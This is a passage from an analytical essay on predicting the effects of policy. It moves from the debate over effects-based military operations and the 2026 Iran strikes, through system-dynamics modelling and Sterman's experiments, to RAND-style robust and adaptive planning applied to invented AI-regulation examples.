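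Van Riper had also put his view into practice in the summer of 2002, when he commanded the opposing side in Millennium Challenge, a war game in which Joint Forces Command tried out its new concepts. The game cost about $250 million and mixed live forces with computer simulation. Van Riper's side represented a state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, then launched a mass of missiles that sank 16 US warships in the simulation. The controllers refloated the fleet and restricted what his forces could do, and he gave up his command in protest.

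The episode shows how an opponent can refuse to behave as the plan requires. It is weaker evidence about EBO in particular, because nobody ran the same game with a fleet that had planned in the older way, and that fleet might have sunk too. The part after the restart is even weaker evidence about prediction, because the controllers had taken away most of the opponent's freedom to surprise anyone, which turned an adaptive system into something closer to a closed one. Mattis does not name the exercise. He refers only to "mediocre results" in exercises, experiments and current operations, and gives no figures.

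### The Lebanon war as evidence

Mattis describes one case at length, Israel's 2006 war against the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah. On 12 July Hezbollah fighters crossed the border and abducted two Israeli soldiers. Israel answered mainly with air strikes and long-range fire, sent in large ground forces late, and was still under rocket attack when the war ended a month later. Mattis wrote that various post-war studies listed overreliance on EBO among the main causes of what he called Israel's defeat. He quoted a complaint that thousands of officers could not understand the new terminology they were supposed to put into practice, and called EBO "an intellectual 'Maginot Line'", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

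Hezbollah's preparations support his argument. Ron Tira, an Israeli reserve officer who planned air campaigns, described how the movement expected Israel to attack its "systems" and built a force with hardly any system to attack. Its fighters worked in largely independent cells, and it kept no strategic asset for Israel to bomb. Small squads set up a rocket launcher, loaded it and left within seconds, some of them on bicycles. Hezbollah had understood the theory of war behind Israel's attacks and adapted to it years before the first strike.

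But Israel's planners may have seen the problem coming. Major Dag Henriksen of the Royal Norwegian Air Force Academy found that the Israeli Air Force had said before the war that it could not operate effectively against short-range rockets. In *A Misapplied and Overextended Example* (2012), he checked the three sources Mattis relied on and argued that the real failure was the lack of any strategy.

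Avi Kober, an Israeli scholar, had offered nine explanations for the army's poor performance, including bad generalship, inexperienced politicians, years of policing duties that had worn down its fighting skills, and a centralised supply system. He also listed "false" concepts inspired by new military technology, but not EBO itself. Matt Matthews, who wrote for a US Army centre, did blame EBO. Henriksen thought Matthews's study was one-sided because it barely discusses whether Israel's leaders had decided what they wanted.

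The third source is the official inquiry by the Winograd Commission (2008), which had to address the Israeli public's sense of crisis after the war and found failings almost everywhere in the leadership. Its chairman spoke of severe flaws in "strategic thinking and planning" among both politicians and soldiers (Al Bawaba, *Israeli panel*, 2008). The commission's interim report had found that the prime minister decided on war without asking for a detailed military plan. Giora Eiland, who had led Israel's National Security Council until shortly before the war, told Henriksen that "EBO was not the problem". Lambeth (2012) likewise blamed bad decisions at the top and goals that no acceptable use of force could have achieved.

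On this evidence, Lebanon is a poor test of effects-based planning, because Israel's leaders skipped its first step, deciding on the outcome. Wilf Owen complained that this kind of defence lets EBO's supporters disown any failure as EBO done badly. Henriksen treats the theory and the missing strategy as separate causes, but the theory promised victory by influencing the enemy's mind, which may have made it easier to start a war without a plan for fighting on the ground.

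The Israeli case also complicates Mattis's argument. The foreword to Matthews's study blames Israel's trouble on both EBO and Systemic Operational Design, another Israeli planning theory. According to Gregor, the US Army had taken up Systemic Operational Design as its alternative to EBO, and many of the approaches Mattis recommended in 2008 grew out of the Army's experiments with it.

### Service rivalry

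Some airmen thought all these arguments were cover for a fight over money and status. If air power could win wars by itself, the Army and the Marines would lose funding. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes an Army colonel, Gary Cheek, who wrote that many senior Army leaders saw EBO as another attempt to "line Air Force coffers at the expense of land forces". Mattis had also made up his mind more than two years before he took over Joint Forces Command. In 2005, when Van Riper sent Marine and Army leaders an angry message about EBO, Mattis replied that he disagreed with nothing in it.

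Rivalry is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, and one of Mattis's claims holds up poorly. He wrote that precision strikes alone had proved ineffective in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and in Kosovo in 1999. Carpenter and Andrews answered that no American operation uses only one kind of force, so judging one "alone" is pointless. Ken White, a commenter at Small Wars Journal, sided with Mattis, recalling that troops entering Kuwait in 1991 had found much of Iraq's equipment intact and that NATO aircraft had bombed many decoys in Kosovo. Both sides are arguing about how much bombing achieves, but the three wars as Mattis describes them do not help to show whether planners can predict what it will achieve.

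Mattis's argument about free will does not depend on his motives, and it was not unique to the ground forces. Air Force doctrine from 2007, which Carpenter and Andrews quote in defending effects-based operations, already described war as a clash of complex adaptive systems in which cause and effect are often hard to trace. By 2008 the two sides disagreed less about whether war is predictable than about whether a method with "effects" in its name would keep leading people to treat it as predictable.

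### How far the order reached

The order bound only Joint Forces Command, which could no longer use, sponsor or export EBO and its two additions. Mattis had no authority over joint doctrine, the manuals all the services share, and he left them in force as the official guidance on effects. Those manuals already used much of the EBO vocabulary. Carpenter and Andrews counted no uses of "effects" in the 1995 edition of the joint planning manual, three in the 2002 edition and 124 in the latest. Mattis thought the manuals kept little of the original deterministic idea. Van Riper disagreed, and complained that they still included the joint command's diagram of nodes and links.

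Still, the order had influence outside the command because the command had the leading role in writing joint concepts. The Army had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. Within weeks Van Riper was telling reporters that "the debate is over", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in October 2008. The Air Force did not object in public, perhaps because the defence secretary had dismissed its civilian head and its chief of staff that summer.

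The Air Force, however, kept the idea. By the start of 2013 it was about to issue a manual in favour of an "effects-based approach to operations", which it described as a way of thinking that did not require any particular strategy. The Pentagon had abolished Joint Forces Command in 2011.

In 2020 Michael Adams, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, described the compromise in War Room, the Army War College's online journal. Joint doctrine and most of the services had abandoned EBO as a concept, but "effects" remained as the link between tasks and objectives. Adams thought the term was useful because it reminds planners that an act has many unintended consequences, which they have to watch for. His example was the German victory over Russia at Tannenberg in 1914. A German general's botched attack drew the Russians forward and showed how slowly they moved. His replacements had not predicted this,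 but they noticed it in time to use it to destroy a Russian army.

### Iran in 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raised the question again. The first strikes hit hundreds of targets, including the Supreme Leader's office compound, and President Donald Trump called on Iran's security forces to lay down their arms. In *The Limits of Airpower Against Iran*, written for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Grieco took the goal to be regime change in all but name. She argued that bombing can destroy buildings and kill commanders but cannot "reorder domestic politics", and that air power alone has never toppled a government.

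Schmitt reviewed the campaign in August in *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026) and judged air power "both essential and insufficient". According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026), he finds that air power is unlikely to bring strategic victory alone but is very useful for shaping a wider campaign. Mattis came to a similar view of air power.

These analysts don't quite agree with Mattis about prediction, however. Escalation Trap's *The Illusion of Control* holds that regime change "is not an engineering problem", but a few lines later it calls Iran's political reaction predictable. It argues that under foreign attack, people who had put the clergy or the Supreme Leader first would put Iran first, moderates would lose influence, and the security services would tighten their control. Grieco also made a forecast when she wrote that the bombing was unlikely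 to produce the result Trump had promised. Both forecasts rely on what usually happened in earlier wars, which requires no model of Iran's inner workings. Mattis's own case against relying on air strikes depends on the same sort of pattern. If he were right that nobody can accurately predict the outcome of an action, he could not have been confident that bombing alone would disappoint.

Patterns like this can be wrong in a particular case, and they depend on which cases the analyst counts. CSIS's *Would Air Strikes Against Iran Work?* finds that air power alone has consistently brought "stunning results" when the objectives suited it, although strikes on Yemen in 2025 may have strengthened the Houthi movement they were meant to weaken. Even when a pattern correctly predicts the direction of an effect, the force and time required can remain uncertain. In *After the strike*, Talmadge describes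 an earlier air campaign that reached its goal but took about ten times as many aircraft, and about ten times as long, as planners had first forecast.

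## What system-dynamics models can and cannot predict

Practitioners of system dynamics write down how the parts of a system act on one another, then use a computer to work out what follows over time. Grieco's forecast for Iran relied instead on the record of similar cases. Jay Forrester and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began developing system dynamics in 1956 and applied it first to companies, then to cities, and finally to the whole world.

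### Stocks, flows and loops

A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, such as the chips in a country's data centres. Flows are the rates at which things enter or leave it, here the chips bought and scrapped each year. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, writes the relation as

$$S_t = S_0 + \int_0^t (A_\tau - L_\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $S$ is the stock, $A$ the rate at which new units arrive and $L$ the rate at which old ones are lost. Stocks make a system slow to respond. If a government stopped all chip imports tomorrow, its data centres would be as full as they are today, and would empty only as the chips wore out.

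Modellers call feedback that amplifies a change a reinforcing loop, and feedback that dampens it a balancing loop. In a reinforcing loop, a chipmaker that sells more can invest more, and so sells more again. In a balancing loop, a shortage raises prices, which attract new suppliers, who end the shortage. A balancing loop with a long delay overshoots, because corrections keep arriving after they are no longer needed. Sterman's example is a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, because the first one has not come yet.

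### Forrester's case against intuition

In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) argued that people usually describe the parts of a social system correctly but misjudge how those parts will behave together. He found that managers in troubled companies knew their own surroundings well and had good reasons for what they did. But when he combined their policies in a simulation, the policies were often enough to cause the trouble, whatever happened in the market.

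Forrester wanted people to supply the assumptions and a computer to trace the consequences, because a computer does that step reliably. He thought a shortage of data was rarely the problem. The promoters of operational net assessment, the US military's database of the adversary, assumed the opposite.

When critics said that nobody knows enough to model a society, he asked how anyone could then know enough to pass laws for one. This is a good answer to a legislator who trusts intuition, but a weaker one to Mattis, who would have made only short forecasts and corrected them on the spot.

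Forrester's main example came from work with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston. A city builds cheap housing for poor people who are living badly. The housing attracts more poor people and takes up land that employers could have used, so there are more workers and fewer jobs. Incomes fall until the area is no more attractive than anywhere else, and the worse conditions create pressure for more cheap housing. Forrester concluded that depressed areas had too much low-income housing and that cities should remove some of it to make room for businesses.

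The conclusion depends on how strongly cheap housing attracts people. If poor families move mainly for work or to be near relatives, the loop is weak and demolition would leave them with fewer homes. Many other causes could explain the decline of American cities over several decades, which Forrester thought confirmed his model. Critics can still see exactly which assumption to attack, which Forrester considered one of the method's main advantages.

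Jay Forrester drew three general warnings from system-dynamics models. Most policy changes barely affect a social system. The few points where a change has a large effect are not where people expect, and people who find one tend to change it in the wrong direction. A policy that helps for five or ten years often does harm later. He presented all three as findings from his group's models of companies, cities and the world, so they are only as well supported as those models.

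### How people misread feedback

Policy resistance is the tendency of a system's reactions to cancel a policy's intended effect. In *All models are wrong*, Sterman (2002) writes that leaders increasingly recognise that they are causing the persistent problems they are trying to solve. He designed experiments to find out why.

*Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes an experiment in which 49 people each managed the part of a simulated economy that builds machines. The players included MIT students, economists and several company presidents. Each turn represented two years, and the players' only decision was how much new capacity to order. Their score was the average gap between the production their customers wanted and their capacity, so lower was better. Because it takes machines to build machines, every order for more capacity also added to the demand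 the player was trying to meet.

The economy started in balance. Makers of consumer goods ordered 450 units a turn. Each turn, a tenth of the player's 500 units of capacity wore out, so the player needed another 50 units to replace it. In the third turn the goods makers raised their orders to 500 without warning and kept them there until the game ended after 36 turns. Nothing else disturbed the system, and the player could see every number except future orders.

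The best possible response restored balance in five turns and scored 19. The players averaged 591, about 31 times worse. Without one disastrous game, the average was still 432, nearly 23 times the best possible score. Only four players regained balance before the end. A typical player reacted to the extra demand by ordering heavily, saw the shortage get worse, ordered still more, and ended up with over 1,600 units of capacity. That player then ordered nothing for years, let capacity fall too far, and set off a second boom.

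Sterman found that a simple rule described most players' choices:

$$\text{orders} = \text{replacements} + \alpha\,(\text{stock wanted} - \text{stock held}) + \beta\,(\text{orders wanted in the pipeline} - \text{orders already there})$$

Orders cannot fall below zero, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly the player reacts to each gap. For 27 of the 49 players, $\beta$ was zero or too small to distinguish from zero, meaning they behaved as if they had forgotten the machines they had already ordered.

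Sterman then ran the players' average decision rule in a simulation where orders no longer added to demand, and the economy quickly returned to balance. So the players' rule would have been sensible if their orders had not affected demand. A regulator who predicts how companies will respond to a regulation from how they behave without it makes the same mistake.

The rule explained 85% of the variation in the players' orders. But when Sterman used it to simulate whole games, the simulated scores accounted for only 21% of the variation in the real scores, presumably because each small error changed the situation for the next decision. For about a fifth of the players, the fitted rule produced mathematical chaos, where two runs that start almost identically end up far apart. A modeller could confidently have predicted that nearly everyone would overshoot, but not how badly a particular player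 would do.

The Beer Distribution Game gave similar results with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory in a chain, each run by one player. Customers' orders rose once, from four cases a week to eight, and stayed there. Sterman analysed the 11 of about 48 games that had accurate records. On average, the factory's orders peaked at 32 cases a week, and teams' costs were ten times what a well-tuned ordering rule would have produced. Most players blamed outside events for swings they had caused themselves.

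An agency could cause similar swings by tightening a rule before companies have had time to comply with the first version. Like the diner, it would be reacting to a gap that its earlier decision was already going to close.

### A ban on chip imports

A small invented model can show what this kind of reasoning offers a policymaker. A state imports 100 units of chips a year and makes 20, and its home output grows by 30% a year. Then a rival bans most sales to it, which cuts imports to 20. Customers who can no longer buy abroad turn to home producers, who earn more, invest more and grow at some faster rate $g$. The figures do not describe China, which has faced real American controls on chips since 2022. After $t$ years, annual supply is

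$$\text{without the ban: } 100 + 20(1.3)^t \qquad \text{with the ban: } 20 + 20(1+g)^t$$

The ban's first-order effect is a fall in supply from 120 units to 40. Its second-order effect is faster growth at home, a reinforcing loop that works against the ban. The two paths cross when

$$(1+g)^t - 1.3^t = 4$$

The banned state overtakes its no-ban path just after year 3 if $g$ is 80%, and just before year 7 if $g$ is 40%.

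Annual supply is a flow, however, and a state that wants to train AI systems needs a stock of chips. The total it has received since the ban started takes longer to catch up:

| Home growth under the ban | First full year with higher annual supply | First full year with a higher total since the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 5 |
| 40% | 7 | 11 |
| 35% | 9 | 13 |
| 30% | never | never |

Old chips wear out, so early losses matter less over time, and the stock of chips in use would catch up between the dates in the second and third columns.

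The model is useful for showing the loop, which a planner who thought only about the first year would miss. It also gives the direction, but only if the ban speeds up home growth. If the rival also stops selling chipmaking equipment, $g$ could fall below 30%, and the banned state would drop further behind every year. The date depends on a number that nobody knows beforehand.

The model also has no balancing loop to limit growth. At 80% growth a year, home output after ten years would be over 7,100 units, about 60 times the state's total supply before the ban. Home producers would run short of engineers, electricity or customers long before that.

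But the planner does not have to wait seven years to learn which row of the table is right. Two years after the ban, home output would be about 65 units if $g$ were 80% and about 39 if it were 40%, so the early figures would narrow down the date considerably. They could still be misleading if output grew in a burst as factories filled unused capacity.

### The fight over the world models

Forrester's model of the world had five stocks: population, capital, natural resources, pollution, and the share of capital devoted to farming. In the basic run, falling quality of life stopped population growth by 2020, and dwindling resources then reduced the population. When Forrester cut resource use by 75% after 1970, the population kept growing until pollution reduced it to a sixth of its peak within 20 years, a worse decline than in the basic run.

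Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues published a larger version as *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. They prepared it for the Club of Rome, a private group concerned with the world's long-term problems.

The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's model in a 1973 article, "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data", mainly because "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data". He tested Forrester's assumption about population against a plot of real birth rates and national income, and it looked badly wrong.

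The chemist Ugo Bardi, a strong supporter of system dynamics, recounts the dispute in *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018). Forrester replied that Nordhaus had taken one equation and held pollution, crowding and food constant, while all three were changing in the real data. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates fell with income roughly as they had in reality. Myrtveit reexamined the dispute in *The World Model Controversy* (2005) and, according to Bardi, agreed with Forrester.

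Forrester seems to have won that exchange, but a rough match in one sector says little about the forecast for the whole world. Nordhaus had a better argument 20 years later, when the Meadowses and Jørgen Randers published an update. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, built a simple economy with limited land and resources, in which living standards had to fall. He then added steady technical progress and assumed that producers could substitute other inputs for scarce ones. Now output per person would grow for ever as long as

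$$h > (1-\omega-\delta)\,n + \lambda\mu$$

Here $h$ is the yearly rate of technical progress, $n$ is population growth, and $\mu$ is the share of remaining resources used each year. The shares of output that go to labour, capital and resources are $\omega$, $\delta$ and $\lambda$. If $\omega = 0.6$, $\delta = 0.2$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $n = 1\%$ and $\mu = 0.5\%$, then $h$ only has to exceed 0.25% a year. In developed countries it had run at about 1% to 2%.

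As in the chip model, the outcome depends on whether one number falls above or below a threshold. *Limits* tested many variations of its model, but none included continuing technical progress, so the model kept producing collapse. Nordhaus compared this to putting dead bunnies into a hat and pulling dead rabbits out. He also admitted that theory could not settle the matter, and that critics would have been wrong to call decline impossible. He showed that even a tiny model of population and food can behave chaotically, which is similar to what Sterman found in his players' rules.

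A group at the University of Sussex had made a similar point in *Models of Doom* (1973). They reran the world models with modest continuing improvements in resource supply and pollution control, and the collapse receded or disappeared. They also examined the data in detail and, according to Resilience, judged some of it too thin for the purpose but never claimed, as Nordhaus had, that there was none.

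The planning scholar Douglass Lee raised a more practical objection in "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973), which examined the big computer models American planners had built for their cities in the 1960s. He concluded that they had achieved essentially none of their goals, and that for each purpose there was either a cheaper way to get the answer or a more useful question to ask. The models needed enormous amounts of data but gave results too coarse for actual decisions, a problem Mattis's headquarters also had. Lee's criticism applies less to a model as small as the chip example, which costs nothing to build and can be wrong in only a few places.

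The record since then is mixed. In 2008 Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, compared 30 years of data with the 1972 scenarios and found a good match with the "standard run", which ends in collapse around the middle of this century. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared more recent data with four scenarios from a later version of the model. The two closest matches were a scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline.

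Neither comparison is much of a test of whether collapse will happen, because the scenarios are similar until about now and differ mainly afterwards. The 1992 update is a clearer test. In its baseline run, as Nordhaus summarises it, food per person peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40% over three decades, and industrial output per person peaks around 2010. In reality, both are higher now than in those years.

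### Models for learning

Defenders reply that nobody should have read the runs as forecasts for particular dates. In *Computer Modeling*, Donella Meadows recalls a woman who had heard that the MIT group had a world model and phoned to ask it where to find her dog. Meadows thought that people who expect perfect information from a model are as mistaken as those who think models are worthless.

Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, presents the method as a set of tools for learning. On this view, the beer game is useful because it teaches players to expect overshoot in any supply chain with long delays, even though it does not predict the orders a real brewery will receive. Sterman still expects modellers to use data, and elsewhere he called those who ignore numerical data or skip statistical tests "sloppy and lazy".

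The modellers had earlier made bolder claims. In 1972 *Limits* stated that population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century", provided the present system did not change much. *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975), a critique published by the RAND Corporation, concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated the case for their model. If modellers disown a forecast only after its date has passed, they get the same protection that Wilf Owen complained of in EBO. They can avoid this by saying in advance which results they are willing to be judged on. In the chip example, they would name the acceleration of home output but not the year of overtaking.

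### When behaviour shifts with the policy

The economist Robert Lucas raised a deeper problem in 1976. Forecasters estimate how people will respond to a policy from how they behaved in the past, but that behaviour depended on what people expected under the old policy, so a new policy can change it. In the standard example, economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some thought governments could reduce unemployment by allowing higher inflation. But once workers and firms came to expect the inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the trade-off largely disappeared.

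In the chip model, the Lucas critique applies to $g$. Home producers will build new factories if they expect the ban to last, and hold back if they expect the rival to lift it in two years. The same ban could therefore lead to growth of 80% or 40%, depending on how long the rival says it will last and whether producers believe that. An estimate of $g$ from an earlier, temporary ban would probably be too low for a ban that producers expect to last.

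The state might also react before the ban begins. If it doubled its imports during a year's notice, it would hold 100 extra units, nearly half of the 206 it would otherwise go without before catching up at 80% growth. The equations leave this out because they begin on the day of the ban.

Sterman's experiments are a partial answer to Lucas's argument, which has most force when people look ahead intelligently. Sterman's players, some of them economists, mostly did not, and they kept using a rule that made things worse. But they were new to the game, and Sterman expected people to learn where results come quickly and clearly. His example is inexperienced drinkers, who eventually learn that alcohol takes time to work. He expected much less learning where the results arrive after the decision-maker has left the job.

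AI companies will probably learn faster than Sterman's players did. There are few leading labs, they employ people to study new rules, and they see within months whether a different way of training works better. Kaplan's forecast that a limit on perplexity would push labs into reinforcement learning allows for this adaptation, because it starts from what the labs would want under the new rule. A modeller who extrapolated the labs' current spending on reinforcement learning would miss the shift. Government agencies are in a worse position to learn because they may wait years to see a rule's effects.

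### Models of AI governance

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI shares the features of complex adaptive systems, including feedback loops and cascading effects. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulation often moves harm to places where monitoring is weaker, and that delayed feedback makes the harm hard to attribute. Both arguments are verbal, and few people have tried to express them as equations, as Forrester would have wanted. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, finds little work that quantifies the effects of proposed AI rules.

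Most of the existing models are evolutionary games, in which strategies that pay better spread through a population. In the standard form, if $x$ is the share of developers who comply with a rule,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,(\pi_{\text{comply}} - \pi_{\text{defect}})$$

where $\pi$ is the payoff from each choice. Compliance spreads whenever it pays better, and the size of the difference sets the speed.

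*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) models a game among three populations: users who trust an AI system or not, developers who comply or not, and regulators who enforce or not. In one version, users decide based on the regulators' reputation, which everyone knows before the game starts. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can watch the regulators, and reports an earlier finding that safe development required users to base their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were. It also compares the game's predictions with how language models behave in the same roles. Agreement between the two would not show that either resembles a real agency.

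*Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between users and developers. Each user follows one of five strategies, such as always adopting the technology, which differ in how much the user checks its output. Regulators are not players, and a rule appears only as a change in the developers' payoffs. The model can therefore show whether tougher penalties favour safe development, but not how a regulator reacts when developers find a way round them, and that reaction is part of many cascades.

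These games also treat developers as a population whose members gradually switch to more successful strategies. That assumption fits thousands of small companies building on other firms' models better than it fits a handful of leading labs, whose chief scientists respond to one another's proposals within days. Using any of the games to make forecasts would also require measuring the payoffs, such as what a lab loses by complying.

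*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) comes closest to Forrester's approach. It models public trust in institutions and controversies about AI as affecting each other, and examines whether trust recovers after a scandal. Recovery depends on the spectral radius, roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks at each step. If a scandal lowers trust by 10 points, a factor of 0.8 leaves about 3 points of the loss after five steps, while a factor of 1.1 increases the loss to about 16 points.

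The paper's working hypothesis is that people influence one another's trust in AI much as they influence one another's trust in people. In the baseline model, a scandal of any size leaves the factor itself unchanged, so the model leaves out cases where one disaster permanently changes how the public and its institutions deal with each other. Within those limits, a regulator can use the model to consider whether the factor is above or below 1, without knowing any dates. But the estimate would have to be precise, since a factor of 0.95 with a margin of error of 0.1 could mean either recovery or a growing crisis.

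## Planning for many futures: robust and adaptive policy

In the chip example, the year the banned state caught up depended on a growth rate that nobody could know beforehand. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, the RAND researchers Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) suggested that people ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. A planner taking this approach would run the chip model with every plausible growth rate and look for a policy that does tolerably well with most of them, rather than planning around the most likely rate.

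Lempert and his co-authors meant this approach for deep uncertainty, where experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Kaplan and Pachocki's dispute is an example, since they disagree about whether a limit on perplexity would make AI safer at all. Lempert and his co-authors also thought that famous failures of prediction, including *The Limits to Growth*, had discouraged people from analysing the long term. They still used computer models, but not to make forecasts.

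### Robust decision making

A robust policy does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures, whereas an optimal policy is the best one for the future a planner expects. Robust decision making, the method for finding robust policies, starts by sorting a problem into the actions available, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. In the chip example, these would be the ban, the growth rate, the supply of chips, and the equations.

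*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes four steps for choosing a plan. Decision-makers first agree on their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run a model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of assumptions each time. Next, they search the results for what the failures have in common. Finally, the decision-makers compare ways to fix the weakness, and repeat the process until they settle on a plan. RAND calls this running the analysis backward, because it begins with a plan and ends with a description of the futures in which that plan fails.

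RAND tried it on the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and its planners had not considered climate change. In 2007 RAND tested the plan against 200 possible futures up to 2030. It counted the plan as failing in any future where the plan and any water shortages together cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

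Six quantities varied between the runs. The plan did poorly only when three of them changed together: rainfall dropped by 10% or more, the share of rain that soaks into aquifers dropped by 3% or more, and climate change hurt imported water more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan would do fairly well.

RAND then changed the plan so that every five years the agency would compare projected supply with demand and act if the gap exceeded a preset size. The first steps stayed the same, but the number of failures fell to about 30. The agency adopted this version with more early work on recycling and on storing water for dry years, which brought the number down to 25.

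These are counts of model runs, so 120 failures out of 200 does not mean a 60% chance of failure. The improvement also assumes that managers always take the measurement and act on it, as they do in the simulation.

In RAND's other example, people react to the policy, whereas rain does not change in response to a water plan. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress responded with a federal guarantee that would compensate insurers for very large losses if they offered the cover again. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the guarantee, and wanted to know whether renewing it would cost taxpayers money.

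Whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money depended on a cascading effect. Without it, more owners would go uninsured, and after a large attack a future Congress might decide to pay for their losses anyway. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would be expensive. RAND varied the share that Congress paid from 0 to 100%, along with 16 other uncertain quantities. The results depended most on that share and on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses of 2001. The guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both. If the two agencies had assumed almost any compensation above zero, they would have reached the opposite conclusion.

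This is RAND's own account of its success, and Congress may have had other reasons to renew the guarantee. Still, nobody had to foresee what a later Congress would do, because the result went in the same direction for nearly everything it might do. The analysis was easier because the whole reaction could be reduced to one number with a known range, whereas an AI lab can respond to a rule in ways that can't be placed on a scale.

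### A regret table

Regret measures how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. If $C(p,f)$ is the cost of policy $p$ in future $f$, then

$$\text{regret}(p,f) = C(p,f) - \min_q C(q,f)$$

where $q$ runs over all the policies on offer. One simple way to choose a robust policy is to find each policy's largest regret and pick the policy for which it is smallest.

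Suppose a government is choosing among three ways to regulate powerful AI models. It can require licences now, impose no rule, or require labs to report on their models and introduce licensing if what they report crosses a set threshold. AI progress might be slow and benign, fast and benign, or harmful. The costs below are invented, with regrets in brackets.

| Policy | Slow and benign | Fast and benign | Harmful | Largest regret |
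|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence now | 30 (30) | 60 (60) | 20 (0) | 60 |
| No rule | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 100 (80) | 80 |
| Reporting that triggers licensing | 5 (5) | 10 (10) | 45 (25) | 25 |

The licence does the most harm when progress is fast and benign, because it delays the most useful products. The triggered rule is not the best choice in any of the three futures, but it is the best choice under minimax regret because its largest regret is only 25.

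This comparison does not require an estimate of how likely the harmful future is. A government can also use the table to work out how likely that future would have to be for each option to have the lowest expected cost. If the two benign futures are equally likely, having no rule is best when the chance of harm is below 12%, the triggered rule is best between 12% and 60%, and the licence is best above 60%. Two officials who put the chance at 15% and 55% could therefore both vote for the triggered rule.

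The figure of 45 is the weak point because it assumes that the trigger fires reasonably early. If it fires late and the cost in the harmful future rises above 80, the rule's largest regret exceeds 60 and the licence becomes the better choice. Even at exactly 80, the triggered rule has the lowest expected cost only if the chance of harm is between about 27% and 38%. Officials would then need to agree fairly closely on the probability, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

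Comparing the largest regrets also gives a far-fetched future as much weight as a likely one. And someone has to put a number on the harm, when the size of the harm may be what people disagree about.

### Signposts and triggers

The water agency's five-yearly check and the reporting duty are examples of adaptive policy. Researchers at RAND's European branch worked out the approach in the 1990s for Dutch ministries that had to plan airports without knowing how air travel would develop. RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) describes that first version. Walker, Rahman and Cave published a general account in 2001.

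*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes the approach in five steps. The planner first sets objectives, then assembles a basic plan to meet them, and third strengthens that plan against foreseeable trouble. For the reporting duty, planners could mitigate a likely harm by exempting very small firms, and hedge against an uncertain one, labs moving abroad, by agreeing on common standards with other countries. They can also act early to seize likely opportunities or make success more likely.

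The fourth step is to choose signposts and triggers. A signpost is information to track, and a trigger is the value at which a prepared action starts. For the reporting duty, the signpost might be the share of attempts in which independent testers get dangerous help from a model, and the trigger might be 5%.

In the fifth step, the planner prepares four kinds of response. A defensive action protects the plan without changing it, for example by clarifying a definition that labs have misread. A corrective action adjusts the plan, such as by turning a reporting requirement into a licensing requirement. A capitalising action takes advantage of good news. Reassessment means starting again because the assumptions behind the plan have failed.

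Reassessment matters most for cascading effects because it is the only response that does not have to be designed for a particular surprise. In the 1997 version, planners set limits beyond which their analysis no longer holds, and crossing one starts a review. Compute thresholds, which assume that the strongest models take the most computation, could have worked this way. McCandlish's disclosure that several frontier Claude models fell below the threshold would then have triggered a review automatically.

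### Pathways and sell-by dates

Haasnoot and her colleagues thought adaptive policymaking gave too little guidance on the order in which to take actions. They combined it with a technique called adaptation pathways, which gives every action a sell-by date. After that date the action will no longer meet the plan's objectives, and the date comes sooner in some futures than in others. A rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

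The combined method has ten steps. Planners define success in numbers, compare it with what would happen if they did nothing new, list possible actions, and estimate when each would stop being good enough. They then draw the possible sequences as something like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its estimated date, and stations mark where planners can switch to another action. After choosing a few preferred routes and adding triggers, they write a plan that separates what has to happen now from what can wait. The last two steps are to carry out the plan and keep monitoring.

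They illustrated it with the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores much of the fresh water for the Netherlands. The existing policy looked likely to work for about 30 years, and small improvements would add about ten more. Raising the water level by 10 centimetres, which needs no new infrastructure, would work until 2050–2060. Raising it by 60 centimetres would work until 2070–2090, and by 1.1 metres until after 2100, with more damage to nature at each step.

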